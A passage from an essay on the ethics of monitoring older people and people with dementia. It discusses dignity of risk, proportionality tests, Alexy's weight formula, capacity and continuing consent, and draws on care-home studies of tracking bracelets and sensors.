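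A man with terminal cancer is considering an assisted death in a country where it is legal. He asks a chatbot what the process involves and how other families have coped. Death is irreversible, but his illness won't pass, and a delay could use up much of the time he has left. If doctors have to assess his state of mind before they can help him, that assessment already serves as something like Feinberg's tribunal. Treating his questions as an emergency would be overreach, and sending the police would also be cruel.

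Soft paternalists may also worry that old, disabled or marginalised people will feel pushed towards death by relatives or institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no unequivocal support for this in studies of places that have legalised assisted suicide. The worry is still a reason to ask him about pain, low mood and pressure from his family, and to listen to what he says, but it isn't a reason to alert anyone. His diagnosis doesn't rule out a crisis, however. If he writes at three in the morning that he can't bear being a burden and will end it now, alone, he is in much the same position as the man who lost his job.

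### Everyday risk and an 84-year-old who refuses monitoring

Most of the risks in old age are undramatic and last for years. The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, who wrote about it in 1972. He thought well-meaning carers smothered people by removing every hazard from their lives. Ordinary life involves the chance of failing or getting hurt, and people who are never allowed to take that chance lose experience, hope and the standing of an adult. Disability and elder care have since widely adopted the idea. It means that protection takes something away from people and that their carers seldom consider this loss, not that risk is good in itself.

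In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old woman lives alone and has fallen twice. She would pass any legal test of capacity, and she understands that she may fall again and might lie on the floor until morning. Her son offers to pay for radar sensors in every room, but she refuses because she doesn't want anything in the house keeping track of her.

Feinberg lists five factors that bear on whether a risk is reasonable: the probability of harm, its seriousness, how likely the risk is to achieve the person's goal, how much they value that goal, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. The woman refusing the radar has a considerable chance of falling, and the harm could be grave. But refusing is certain to get her what she wants, a home where nothing observes her. Feinberg calls the value she places on this "the intimately personal factor", and an outsider is badly placed to judge it. He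 gives the example of a heart patient who keeps working hard at something important despite the risk of a sudden fatal attack, and who may not be unreasonable at all.

Her son can help most with the remaining question, whether a safer way exists. A pendant alarm, grab rails or a phone call every morning might remove much of the danger without anyone observing her all day. He should also make sure she knows how bad a night on the floor can be. If she has heard all this and still refuses the radar, he should accept her decision. Mill would agree, because harm to her is a danger and not a certainty.

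Her son could object that he will be the one lying awake with worry. His worry is real, and it entitles him to say what he can and can't do for her, but not to have information about her movements. He might also argue that after a fall she would wish she had agreed. Arneson explains that this isn't enough for Feinberg, who judges a choice by how voluntary it is when made, which later regret doesn't change. This can sound harsh, but the alternative would let anyone overrule a choice by predicting regret.

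A more troubling objection is that "dignity of risk" can become an excuse. A care service short of money may find it convenient to respect a refusal and do nothing more. It would be neglect if nobody offered her the pendant or asked again after her next fall.

People who work in care disagree about when to override a person's choice for their own good. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reviews studies of care robots. In one, older people and carers from several countries agreed that autonomy should come first except where safety was at risk, an exception that covers nearly every hard case. In another, researchers asked about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the person asked, but caregivers thought they needed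 the observation to do their job. The researchers then used the findings to design software that analyses joint movements instead of storing camera footage, which eases the conflict but leaves the person under observation.

### Relational autonomy and what "safety versus autonomy" leaves out

Philosophers who defend relational autonomy think people develop and use the ability to run their own lives through relationships and social conditions, which can strengthen or weaken it. They therefore find it misleading to picture the 84-year-old as making up her mind alone, as the discussion has so far. On their view, a person can depend on others and still be autonomous. For example, a daughter may increase her father's autonomy by explaining a form slowly, or reduce it by sighing whenever he disagrees.

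Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, uses the ethicist George Agich's distinction between the ideal autonomy of an independent, fully competent person and the "actual autonomy" of older people who rely on others. Actual autonomy depends on keeping one's sense of identity. A sensor that lets someone with dementia stay in their own home might support actual autonomy, because their sense of identity is likely to last longest there.

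The relational view of autonomy is a more realistic account of old age, but it can also be abused. If autonomy means being true to who one is, relatives who are confident they know "the real her" can overrule what she says today. A safer way to use the relational view is to ask why someone refuses. The 84-year-old may be afraid that her son will use the radar data to argue for a nursing home. If so, a promise about who sees the data, and what they may do with it, would respect her more than another conversation about hip fractures.

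Monitoring also affects people other than the older person and whoever worries about them. Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’*, spent 175 hours observing three dementia care homes in northern England and interviewed 36 staff, relatives and residents, only three of whom were residents. They argue that the usual debate about safety and autonomy overlooks surveillance of staff and unequal access to suitable equipment.

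Managers at one home put sensors on bedroom doors to check that night staff were making their rounds, and deliberately didn't tell them beforehand. Another home could afford a location system for only part of the building, so a resident who walked out of range set off repeated false alerts. A care worker described a previous employer that set time targets for answering alarms. Staff there would leave the resident they were helping, switch off the alarm in another room, and go back.

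That last practice undermines the idea of a trade between safety and autonomy, because the resident in the other room had given up some privacy and gained very little safety. Hall and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that good dementia care has no simple hierarchy of values and requires continual reassessment of each person. Safety and autonomy can still conflict, as they plainly do for the 84-year-old. But a family that thinks only about those two values will probably forget to ask who will respond when the alarm goes off.

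It may also overestimate how involved the person with dementia is. *Distant Presence* (2026) describes an interview study in which people with dementia were rarely aware of the technology, while their relatives felt it made life easier and safer.

### Overcoming a refusal of technology

People with dementia often refuse care. They may not have understood the question, may dislike being talked to like a child, or may not want what is offered. Nordgren thinks carers should accept the refusal by default, whether it concerns a meal or a fall detector. But he argues that pressure to accept technology needs more justification than pressure to accept food, medication or washing.

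His main reason is that people need food, medication and washing for survival, health or hygiene, whereas most assistive technology is a potentially useful extra. He also argues that commercial opportunity and the wish to save on care help drive the technology, and that pressing someone to accept a device is particularly hard to defend when they or their family must pay for it. Past preferences can strengthen the contrast between basic care and technology. A man who refuses lunch today has eaten lunch all his life, which is good evidence of what he would want, but he has no such history with a motion sensor and may have distrusted gadgets long before he became ill.

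Nordgren sets out eight ways of influencing someone who has refused, from the gentlest to the most forceful:

| Method | Example with technology | How far it controls the person |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised information | Explain the sensor at the person's own level | Not at all |
| Rephrasing the question | Suggest trying the alarm as a test | Not at all |
| Rational persuasion | Give reasons, such as quicker help after a fall | Not at all |
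| Nudging | Present sensors as the standard arrangement | Slightly |
| Incentive | Promise that the children will send chocolates | Depends on the size of the reward |
| Appeal to authority | Call it doctor's orders | Substantially |
| Deception | Lay a new floor without mentioning its sensors | Fully |
| Coercion | Make someone with severe dementia wear a GPS tag | Fully |

The order is sensible, but rephrasing isn't always as innocent as Nordgren suggests. If the family intends the alarm to be permanent, calling it a test is already mildly deceptive.

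His verdicts differ by device. For fall detectors, he allows the methods down to nudging, and probably incentives and appeals to authority too. He thinks even deception or coercion might be acceptable for someone who falls very often, particularly if severe dementia prevents them from using an ordinary alarm button. He doubts that hiding a GPS tag in a person's shoes could be justified, because a carer could walk with them instead. He is even more wary of an alert that goes off when someone leaves a set area, since it might reveal a trip to the pub. Pressuring someone into video calls with family defeats the purpose, because nobody can force a real conversation.

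The argument depends on the distinction between essential care and useful extras, but what counts as essential can change. A fall detector may be close to essential for someone with severe dementia who lives alone, as Nordgren accepts. A care service can also make a device essential by cutting home visits once the sensors are installed, and it would then be relying on a need it had created. Staffing can limit the alternatives in a similar way. If no carer is free to go on the walk, the real choice may be between a hidden tag and a locked door, which makes the tag look less bad. But whoever decides on the tag should first have to explain why no carer is free.

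None of this justifies putting more pressure on the 84-year-old, who understands what she is refusing. Her son may give her information and reasons, and may raise the matter again when something changes. Software needs a stricter limit than he does because it can repeat a request indefinitely. If a companion robot prompts her every morning to switch on its camera, each prompt is at most a nudge, but after a month she may agree just to make the prompts stop.

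## The proportionality test, step by step

The arguments about paternalism help to decide whether anyone may step in at all, but they are less helpful for choosing between a card in someone's pocket, a tracker and a locked door. Courts use the proportionality test for that kind of choice when a government limits somebody's rights. It consists of four questions in a fixed order, and a measure has to pass all of them.

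### The four questions

British courts mostly follow the wording of Lord Reed, a judge in a 2013 Supreme Court case about the Treasury's decision to cut an Iranian bank off from British finance. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains his version. In slightly plainer words, the questions are:

1. Legitimate aim: is the goal important enough to justify limiting a person's rights?
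2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the goal?
3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure achieve it without unacceptable compromise?
4. Balance: is the likely benefit worth the harm to the people affected?

In care, people often give the aim of monitoring as "safety", which is too vague to test anything against. "Finding him within an hour if he gets lost" is much better, because a family can check whether a device would do that. A precise aim also makes it harder to hide others, such as saving on night staff or sparing a relative worry. Those may be decent aims, but people should defend them openly.

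The suitability test is easy to meet in court, where Lord Reed required only a logical link between the measure and its goal. A family should probably require more, since even a tracker that nobody remembers to charge would meet that standard.

The necessity test is easy to apply too strictly. Lord Reed quoted an American judge who thought that any judge with a little imagination could think of a slightly milder measure. A milder alternative therefore counts only if it would achieve the aim in practice.

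The other judges accepted Lord Reed's four questions, but the majority found the Treasury's order against the bank disproportionate, and he dissented. So careful people can work through the same test and reach opposite conclusions, although they should at least be able to see which question they disagreed on.

### From German police law to Article 8

The test comes from German administrative law, where nineteenth-century courts used it to restrain the police. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later made it central to constitutional rights. German lawyers usually count three steps (suitability, necessity and balance) and treat a legitimate aim as a precondition.

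Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only if the law allows it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, such as protecting health. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies this test more loosely than German or British courts apply theirs. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) notes that European human rights law doesn't strictly separate necessity from balance. The Strasbourg court also leaves national authorities some room for judgement, known as the margin of appreciation.

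Article 8 binds public authorities, such as a council that runs a care home, but not a daughter who buys a tracker. For families, the test is a moral guide that nobody will enforce.

A German terrorism case shows how judges have applied the test to location tracking. Ross (2005), in *Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the Regulation of GPS surveillance*, describes how investigators put a satellite tracker in the car of a bombing suspect's accomplice while also watching the suspect and monitoring his phone and post. The court allowed the tracker, which it considered much less intrusive than listening devices. But it warned that several methods together can intrude more than the sum of their parts, and that the constitution forbids total surveillance. Each extra method also tends to reveal less new information, which makes it harder to justify. The suspect then complained to the European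 Court of Human Rights, which found no breach of Article 8 in *Uzun v. Germany* (2010).

The point about combined methods also applies to care. A bed sensor, a companion robot, a radar unit and a location tag may each be defensible, but together they can show when someone sleeps, whom they talk to and where they go. The German court told investigators to find out what other agencies were already doing before they asked for more surveillance. In a private home, the housing provider may own the door sensor, the son may have installed the camera and a health plan may have supplied the robot, so quite possibly nobody has a full list of the devices. Anyone who wants to add another should make that list first.

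### Related rules in care and public health

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 includes a version of the necessity question in care law for England and Wales. It applies to decisions made for people who can't make them themselves. Under section 1(6), anyone acting for such a person must first consider whether the purpose "can be as effectively achieved" in a way that restricts the person's rights and freedom less. The section doesn't oblige them to choose the less restrictive option in every case. An option that works slightly less well isn't "as effective", so if necessity were the only question, a tiny gain in safety could justify a large loss of freedom.

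The Act partly closes this gap for restraint, which includes restricting someone's movement whether or not they resist. Section 6 requires restraint to be proportionate to how likely the person is to suffer harm and how serious that harm would be. Locking someone in may also amount to a deprivation of liberty, which needs separate legal authorisation.

The best-known scheme in public health is the ladder that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published in *Public Health: Ethical Issues* (2007). Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are doing nothing, giving information, enabling choice, changing defaults, using incentives or disincentives, restricting choice, and eliminating choice. A government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung.

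The bottom rung of the Nuffield ladder is to do nothing "or simply monitor the current situation". Placing monitoring there makes sense for a health ministry counting flu cases, but much less for a camera in a bedroom, where the monitoring is itself a large part of the intrusion. A family therefore has to justify the monitoring as well as whatever someone does with the results.

*Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) gives five conditions for overriding values such as liberty and privacy: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. In its tuberculosis example, if paying patients to finish their treatment works, officials should do that before they detain anyone, and anyone who prefers detention has to show why it is needed. Least infringement applies to how a policy is carried out as well as to which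 policy is chosen. Officials who must break a confidence should disclose only the information needed, and only to the people who need it. A system that alerts a daughter that her father may be lost near the station meets this condition better than one that sends her a map of everywhere he went that week.

None of the four questions covers public justification, which means explaining the decision to the people it affects. It is a useful addition for monitoring, because much monitoring is not explained to the person being watched.

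### How the test differs from cost-benefit analysis

A plain cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses and picks the option with the largest surplus. The proportionality test can reach a different result from the same facts. Suppose a care home could save a lot of money by replacing its night checks with bedroom cameras. Radar would detect falls about as well without taking pictures, but it would cost slightly more. If the residents' discomfort is given a low value, the cost-benefit analysis may favor the cameras. Under the proportionality test, the cameras fail at the necessity step if the home can afford the radar, so the savings are never weighed against the residents' privacy.

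*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), which is about the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, argues that an assessor has to consider the harm to each right separately before balancing. With a single risk score, better health figures could offset a serious loss of privacy without readers of the score knowing.

Each step up in the seriousness of an intrusion also requires a larger increase in justification than the last. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy imagines someone imprisoned for life for dropping a cigar stub. He prefers a scale that doubles at each step because he thinks a method of weighing should make such a punishment look wildly wrong. On his most detailed scale, which has nine steps, the prisoner's freedom outweighs the public interest by 256 to 1.

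An economist could fairly reply that a good cost-benefit analysis would give privacy a high value and consider every alternative, including the radar. Such an analysis might often reach the same result as the test. The test can also use numbers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that protecting rights and quantifying risk are compatible, and that the Act puts the severity of a harm first when combining it with probability. The disagreement is mainly over whether a single total of costs and benefits should decide the matter.

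### A man of 79 who has twice been lost

In an invented case, a 79-year-old man with dementia lives with his daughter and walks alone most mornings. He has been lost twice. The first time a neighbour brought him home, and the second time the police found him after dark, cold and several miles away. He can no longer reliably judge the danger, so there is a good soft paternalist case for doing something. His daughter is considering an identity card, a tracker that she checks only when he is late, continuous tracking with an alert if he crosses a boundary, and a lock on the front door.

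Her aim should be to find him quickly when he is lost, not to stop him walking. Alzheimer Europe's *The ethical issues linked to the use of assistive technology* describes a study in which six people with dementia discussed going out. They talked about fresh air, independence, relieving tension, keeping fit and enjoyment, and none of them called it wandering. When she thinks he is lost, he may only have taken a longer route, and the report notes that a carer and a person with dementia may disagree about what counts as lost.

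| Option | How it helps | What it costs him |
|---|---|---|
| Identity card | A passer-by can ring his daughter | Almost nothing until someone reads it |
| Tracker checked only when he is late | She can find him without depending on strangers | He carries a tag, and she sometimes learns where he is |
| Continuous tracking with boundary alerts | She may learn of trouble before he is due back | Someone can follow every walk, and an unusual one sets off an alert |
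| Locked door | He can't get lost while it stays locked | He loses his walks and the freedom to leave his home |

All four have some connection to the aim, although the card depends on a stranger noticing that something is wrong. It would have been more useful to the neighbour than to a man alone in the dark. The card is such a small burden that he should have one anyway, but it probably isn't enough after the second incident.

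A tracker that his daughter checks only when he is late fills most of that gap. They could agree that she will look if he isn't back half an hour after his usual time. She would have to keep it charged, and the location may be wrong. She should also find out what the device stores, because it may record his whole route even if she never opens the app. In *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (2022), Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi argue that the data a system collects should be proportionate to its task. Their example is a home system that uses motion sensors and smart plugs instead of video. A tracker that keeps only his latest position would follow the same principle.

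Continuous tracking needs a further reason. Half an hour might be too long to wait, for example, if he lives beside a fast road or a river, or goes out on winter nights. Even then, a boundary alert that works only after dark might be enough. Boundary alerts can also backfire. Alzheimer Europe says that residents of understaffed care homes may learn to cross the boundary to get someone to come.

The locked door would prevent more episodes than anything else on the list, but it fails the necessity step as long as a tracker makes his walks reasonably safe. If nothing else worked, his daughter would still have to ask whether the danger justified taking away one of the main pleasures of his day. Her list also leaves out having someone walk with him, because that isn't a product.

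So he should probably have the card and the tracker that she checks when he is late. Howes, Denier and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible general standard in *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care*, where they hold that a locator device is justified when it offers a proportional balance of benefit and harm in the least restrictive manner possible. They drew up questions for families and developers from 64 papers and then consulted 17 people, including relatives, care workers and ethicists. They acknowledge that they consulted nobody with dementia.

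Their questions also address who benefits from the tracker, which the four-part test can miss. If the daughter gets the tracker and still keeps her father indoors, as nursing homes often do with residents they track, he bears the burden of wearing it and she gets all the benefit. Howes and colleagues would have the family agree beforehand on what the device is for, and check later whether he is getting that benefit. If he refuses to wear it, they would want to know whether he objects to being tracked, dislikes the tag, or is saying no to everything that day.

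They deliberately don't say how much autonomy should weigh against safety. The evidence that locators work is mixed, so the benefit is also uncertain. The test can still help when a locator does prevent harm, because safety and freedom don't always compete. Alzheimer Europe cites studies finding that people with dementia who get lost are more likely to move permanently into a care home, so a locator that gets this man home twice a year might keep him out of one.

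### When doing nothing is a form of care

A monitoring assistant might also notice that the man is confused but not in danger. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 carers and practitioners about such moments for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*. Some often chose not to correct the person. One professional carer said that people "get a bit angry with you because that's not their reality". Another said they sometimes told the truth and sometimes didn't, to reduce stress. A family carer said that telling a relative the time used to work but no longer did.

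Suppose the man sets off one morning to catch a bus to a job he left thirty years ago. He sits at the stop for a while and then walks home. If the robot told him he was retired, it would upset him without protecting him. This would fail the first question, because correcting his beliefs isn't by itself an important enough aim to justify distressing him. But if he gets on the bus, the aim of keeping him from getting lost applies, and the robot should tell his daughter.

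Akinrintoyo and Salomons's interviewees made a similar distinction. Ten of the 14 wanted the system to involve a carer in some situations, such as when there was a safety risk or when it was unsure. Eight said disorientation was a particular problem at night, when care homes have fewer staff and relatives are away.

Leaving someone uncorrected is a form of care only if somebody has noticed the confusion and thought about it. Otherwise, "we let him be" could mean that nobody was looking, which would be neglect. This suggests that software should be able to choose to do nothing and record that choice, so that a carer can later check whether it chose well.

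### Alexy's weight formula

The last of the four questions is the vaguest, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas has objected that judges have no rational standards for answering it. Alexy tries to show that weighing one right against another has a structure. His basic rule is that the more a measure harms one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other right.

His best example involves a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free speech. It rated "born Murderer" as a moderate or even light injury, since the magazine had given silly "born" titles to several people, so it found damages for that insult disproportionate. It rated "cripple" as a serious injury and let the damages for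 it stand.

Alexy expresses this kind of reasoning as a formula. Applied to monitoring, with safety on top, it is:

Weight of safety against privacy = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how badly safety would suffer without the measure, and I₂ is how badly the measure intrudes. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. W₁ and W₂ are the importance of the two values apart from this case. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side: 1 if certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. A result above 1 favours the measure, a result below 1 counts against it, and exactly 1 is a tie.

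For the man of 79, suppose safety and privacy have equal general importance, so that W₁ and W₂ cancel out. Getting lost could kill him, so I₁ is 4. It is plausible but not certain that tracking would prevent this, so R₁ is 1/2. The intrusion is certain, so R₂ is 1. If continuous tracking is a serious intrusion on him, the result is (4 × 1/2) ÷ (4 × 1), or 0.5, and the family shouldn't use it. If a tracker that his daughter checks only when he is late is a light intrusion, the result is (4 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1), or 2, and it passes. These values are invented, and changing one of them can change the verdict:

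| What changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous tracking bothers him only moderately | (4 × 1/2) ÷ 2 | 1, a tie |
| Continuous tracking is certain to work | (4 × 1) ÷ 4 | 1, a tie |
| Both of these are true | (4 × 1) ÷ 2 | 2, in favour |
| He hates carrying even the tracker she rarely checks | (4 × 1/2) ÷ 4 | 0.5, against |
| He usually leaves that tracker at home | (4 × 1/4) ÷ 1 | 1, a tie |

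Alexy also uses the formula to work backwards from a ruling. The court upheld Germany's cannabis ban even though it found the lawmakers' factual assumptions only plausible. Alexy infers that the ban must have been a moderate interference at most, because even a public interest of 4 counts for only 2 when its reliability is 1/2. By the same reasoning, if the general weights are equal, even a danger to life can't outweigh a serious and certain intrusion from monitoring when the evidence that the device works is at best plausible.

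The formula covers only balance and doesn't compare a measure with less intrusive options. A locked door might score (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1), which is a tie, but it fails the proportionality test because a less intrusive option is good enough. Someone looking only at the score could wrongly think the door was acceptable.

In a constitutional court, a tie leaves the decision to the elected legislature. A daughter has no electoral mandate, so it seems better to settle a tie by what her father prefers.

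### Can privacy and safety share a scale?

Critics say safety and privacy, like apples and oranges, are too different to compare. *On Apples and Oranges* (2013) quotes the American legal scholar Alexander Aleinikoff, who thinks this overstates the problem, since a grocer can weigh or price both fruits. He thinks the hard part is finding a scale that doesn't just reflect the judge's own preferences.

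Alexy answers that judges compare how much each interest matters from the point of view of the constitution, which gives them a shared standard to argue about. A family has no constitution, so the nearest substitute is probably the man's own outlook, meaning how much he has valued his walks, privacy and safety, and how he reacts now. His relatives can be right or wrong about that outlook, even if they have to guess at parts of it.

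A more technical objection to the numbers is that "light", "moderate" and "serious" are ranks, and nothing shows that serious is exactly twice moderate. The spacing between ranks doesn't matter when both sides are equally certain and important, because the higher rank wins on any rising scale, but it can change the result when reliability differs. On Alexy's scale, a serious danger at reliability 1/2 ties with a certain, moderate intrusion. If the three ranks are worth 1, 10 and 15, the same judgements give 7.5 ÷ 10, or 0.75, and the monitoring fails, while values of 1, 2 and 5 give 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25, and it passes.

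Alexy accepts that nobody can measure these things precisely, and says the numbers only illustrate the structure of the reasoning. That seems the right way to use them. A family can use them to see that its members disagree about how much the tag bothers him but agree about the danger. A company shouldn't build the formula into software and treat 1.25 as a finding.

Rejecting the comparison wouldn't help the daughter either, because she has to do something about the front door. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* similarly argues that criticism of judicial balancing has practical force only if there is a convincing alternative.

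### When the judge is the one who wants the monitoring

A court is supposed to be independent of the government whose measures it reviews, but in care, the person who applies the test is often the relative who wants to sleep better or the manager who wants fewer incidents. This lack of independence is a serious weakness. Alzheimer Europe reports a study in which relatives' support for tracking rested mainly on their own peace of mind. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (Mulvenna, Hutton and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2014 survey by a British care home company in which 87% of relatives and 63% of staff supported visible cameras in its homes, but only 47% of residents did.

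The gap doesn't prove that the relatives were wrong, since they may have known more about abuse or falls. But if only relatives had rated the intrusion, they would probably have rated it lower than the residents did. On Alexy's scale, rating the intrusion one step lower doubles the result.

An ordinary family can adopt some safeguards. The person being monitored, or someone who speaks only for them, should rate how intrusive the monitoring is. Whoever wants the monitoring should have to justify it, and should write down its aim and the alternatives they rejected. In the Iranian bank case, the majority insisted on an "exacting analysis" of the facts behind the Treasury's order, and relatives' factual claims deserve some of the same scrutiny. Howes and colleagues also want decisions to be open to revision when new evidence comes in, which matters because families rarely remove a device that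 seems harmless.

Handing the whole decision to an outsider has its own risks. Lord Reed worried about judges who imagine milder measures without knowing the practicalities or caring about the cost. A social worker can recommend that somebody walk with the man every morning without having to find that person. The daughter's exhaustion should also count if it means she soon won't be able to care for him at home, but she should say so openly and not describe it as concern for his safety.

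### Small intrusions on very many people

The 79-year-old man is the only person who bears the intrusion, and he may also benefit from it. A chatbot provider that scans every conversation for danger intrudes slightly on an enormous number of people, most of whom are in no danger. If each of them rates the intrusion as 1, almost anything seems to pass the test, however large the total intrusion.

Adding up the intrusions isn't a satisfactory answer. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television transmitter, suffering painful shocks while millions watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. By the same reasoning, mild annoyance spread over millions of chatbot users can't outweigh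 a death that the scanning would prevent.

But mass scanning can seriously harm some people, as well as mildly annoying many. Stored conversations that were flagged could leak, which would seriously harm the people in them. If people come to believe that no conversation is private, some who need to talk about suicide will stop doing so. And a false alarm that leads to a call or a visit may be very hard on the person who receives it.

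The provider should therefore go through the four questions for the scanning programme as a whole, and again for each kind of response. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did something similar with covert surveillance against terrorism in *BVerfGE 141, 220* (2016). It accepted the surveillance powers in principle but found several of them disproportionate as parliament had designed them.

For the programme as a whole, necessity is the most demanding question. The provider would have to explain why it needs to store the results of a scan that found nothing, and why staff need to see names. Hine and colleagues describe federated learning, a technique for home sensors that keeps the raw data in the home and sends back only processed results to improve the central system. They point out that it doesn't hide anything from other people in the household. It would therefore do little for someone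 whose main worry is what their son might see.

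## Consent, limited capacity and choices made in advance

A son can justifiably look at his mother's sensor data if she has freely agreed and knows what he will see. Consent is valid if the person giving it has the relevant information, is under no undue pressure and has the capacity to decide. Each of these conditions is harder to meet for monitoring than for most medical treatment, and companies sell monitoring largely for people whose capacity may be in doubt.

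### Capacity for one decision at a time

The legal test in England and Wales is in the Mental Capacity Act. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things:

1. Understand the information relevant to the decision.
2. Retain it for long enough to decide.
3. Use or weigh it in reaching the decision.
4. Communicate the decision, by speech, signs or any other means.

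Anyone judging whether an adult has capacity must start by presuming that the adult does. They must give all practicable help before concluding otherwise, and may not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. Someone who remembers an explanation for only ten minutes can still have capacity if that is long enough to decide.

The test for capacity applies to one decision at a time, so a woman might be unable to manage her investments but able to decide about a sensor in her bedroom. To make that decision, she has to understand what the sensor picks up, who gets the information, what they may do with it, and what could happen to her without the sensor, but not how radar works.

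Weighing information is probably the hardest part of capacity to judge. A man who says "I never fall" an hour after a fall may understand what he has been told and still be unable to apply it to himself. But an assessor who thinks sensors are obviously sensible can easily mistake disagreement for a failure to weigh the information. Families are also more likely to question a parent's capacity when the parent refuses than when the parent agrees, although agreement without understanding isn't valid consent.

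### Why monitoring needs more than one yes

Someone who agrees to a bed sensor agrees to its use every night from then on, rather than to a single event such as a hip operation. That includes nights when they are confused, have a guest, or have forgotten that the sensor exists. Their capacity can change over that time. With dementia it may change even within a day, so a man who discussed the sensor clearly in the morning may not follow the same conversation in the evening.

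Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, point out that people are likely to forget room sensors because they hardly see them. People keep some control over a wearable because they can take it off, but they can avoid a room sensor only by withholding consent or going somewhere else. Devices that bother people less therefore also give them less chance to object.

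The uses of the data may grow too, and consent to the first use doesn't cover later ones. ElliQ's camera gained new health functions over time, and a care home that begins by locating residents may later want to train software on their movements.

All this calls for continuing consent, in which others recheck the agreement over time and the person can withdraw it, including by visible distress or refusal. Many people want this kind of control. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022) surveyed 825 people in an American online cohort, 496 of them over 64 and 201 concerned about their own memory. They asked about location tracking, audio recording to detect changes in brain health, and a video-call robot on wheels. Respondents were fairly comfortable sharing such data with their main carer, but only if they had some control over it. Most people, whatever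 their age, rated all five control options in the survey as very or extremely important, but care technologies didn't offer these as standard.

The simplest control is an off switch. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* insisted on being able to turn monitoring off, to protect their own privacy and that of grandchildren and house guests. Someone with a poor memory may also need reminders that the monitoring exists and can be turned off. But telling a man with dementia every morning that a sensor is monitoring him might frighten him each time. It seems kinder to explain when he asks, when he looks uneasy, or when somebody wants to use the data in a new way.

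### A resident who kept taking off his bracelet

*Ethical Tensions in the Use of Real-Time Location Systems in Dementia Care* (Liougas, Grigorovich and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen without continuing consent, using a composite case based on a research project in a 128-bed care home and a 20-bed hospital unit in Ontario. Robert Jenkins is 83 and has moderate dementia. He walks all over the building, so staff have trouble finding him when his medication is due. The home introduces tracking bracelets that show residents' positions on a screen at the nursing station. A care worker asks Jenkins to wear one only after an administrator has contacted his daughter, who agreed at once.

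At first he admires his "new watch". Later he tugs at it, slides it off, and frowns and shakes his head when staff put it back. One afternoon a care worker brings him the bracelet while he is tending the pot plants. He turns his back, clasps his hands together, goes red and starts breathing fast. She sits down with him and explains that it is for his safety. Once he has calmed down, she fastens it round his ankle, where a colleague thought he might notice it less, and he goes back to his plants.

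*Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care*, by Liougas and Grigorovich, discusses a care home resident who objected to a tracking bracelet after his daughter had consented to it for him. The staff were kind, but they had one hour of training and no guidance on refusals, so they didn't know whether his refusal could override her consent. Liougas and Grigorovich write that the home treated her consent as permanent and his distress as a compliance issue. Under Ontario law, a substitute decision-maker has to act in the person's best interests and take account of their earlier and current wishes, values and beliefs. The daughter agreed before her father had worn the bracelet, so she couldn't have known how he would react to it.

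The bracelet also did very little for him. The main doors were locked, and the system couldn't have located him if he had got outside. The bracelet had a call button, but the home had disabled it. The home also hoped that researchers would use the residents' data to develop clinical algorithms. Liougas and colleagues doubt that the daughter clearly distinguished this research from her father's care.

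He stopped objecting after the staff moved the bracelet to his ankle. That may have solved the problem if he only disliked the feel of the strap. But the staff moved it so that he would notice it less, and he can't withdraw consent to something he has lost track of. Liougas and Grigorovich think his repeated refusals should have led the home to reassess the bracelet and look for alternatives. Checking the pot plants first might have been enough.

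When a man with limited capacity frowns at a monitoring bracelet, staff can't assume he is refusing to be monitored, since he may be tired or in pain. A workable rule would be to leave the bracelet off whenever he resists, offer it again another day, and stop offering it after several refusals unless he faces a serious danger that no milder measure would prevent.

### Eighteen mothers and ten of their children

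Relatives may leave a parent out of the decision because they assume the parent wouldn't understand it. Berridge and Wetle (2019) tested this assumption in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*. They interviewed 18 women aged 61 to 95 who lived alone and received Meals on Wheels, a food delivery service for people who have trouble leaving home. They also interviewed ten of the women's adult children separately.

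The interviewer described location tracking, activity sensors and a web camera that runs day and night. She then asked each person to explain in their own words what information each device collects, who receives it and how. All the women could do this, although all ten children had thought their mothers wouldn't understand the technologies. Seven of the children felt it wasn't important that their mother fully understood, and nine were confident they could talk her into using them.

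The mothers and their children also wanted different things:

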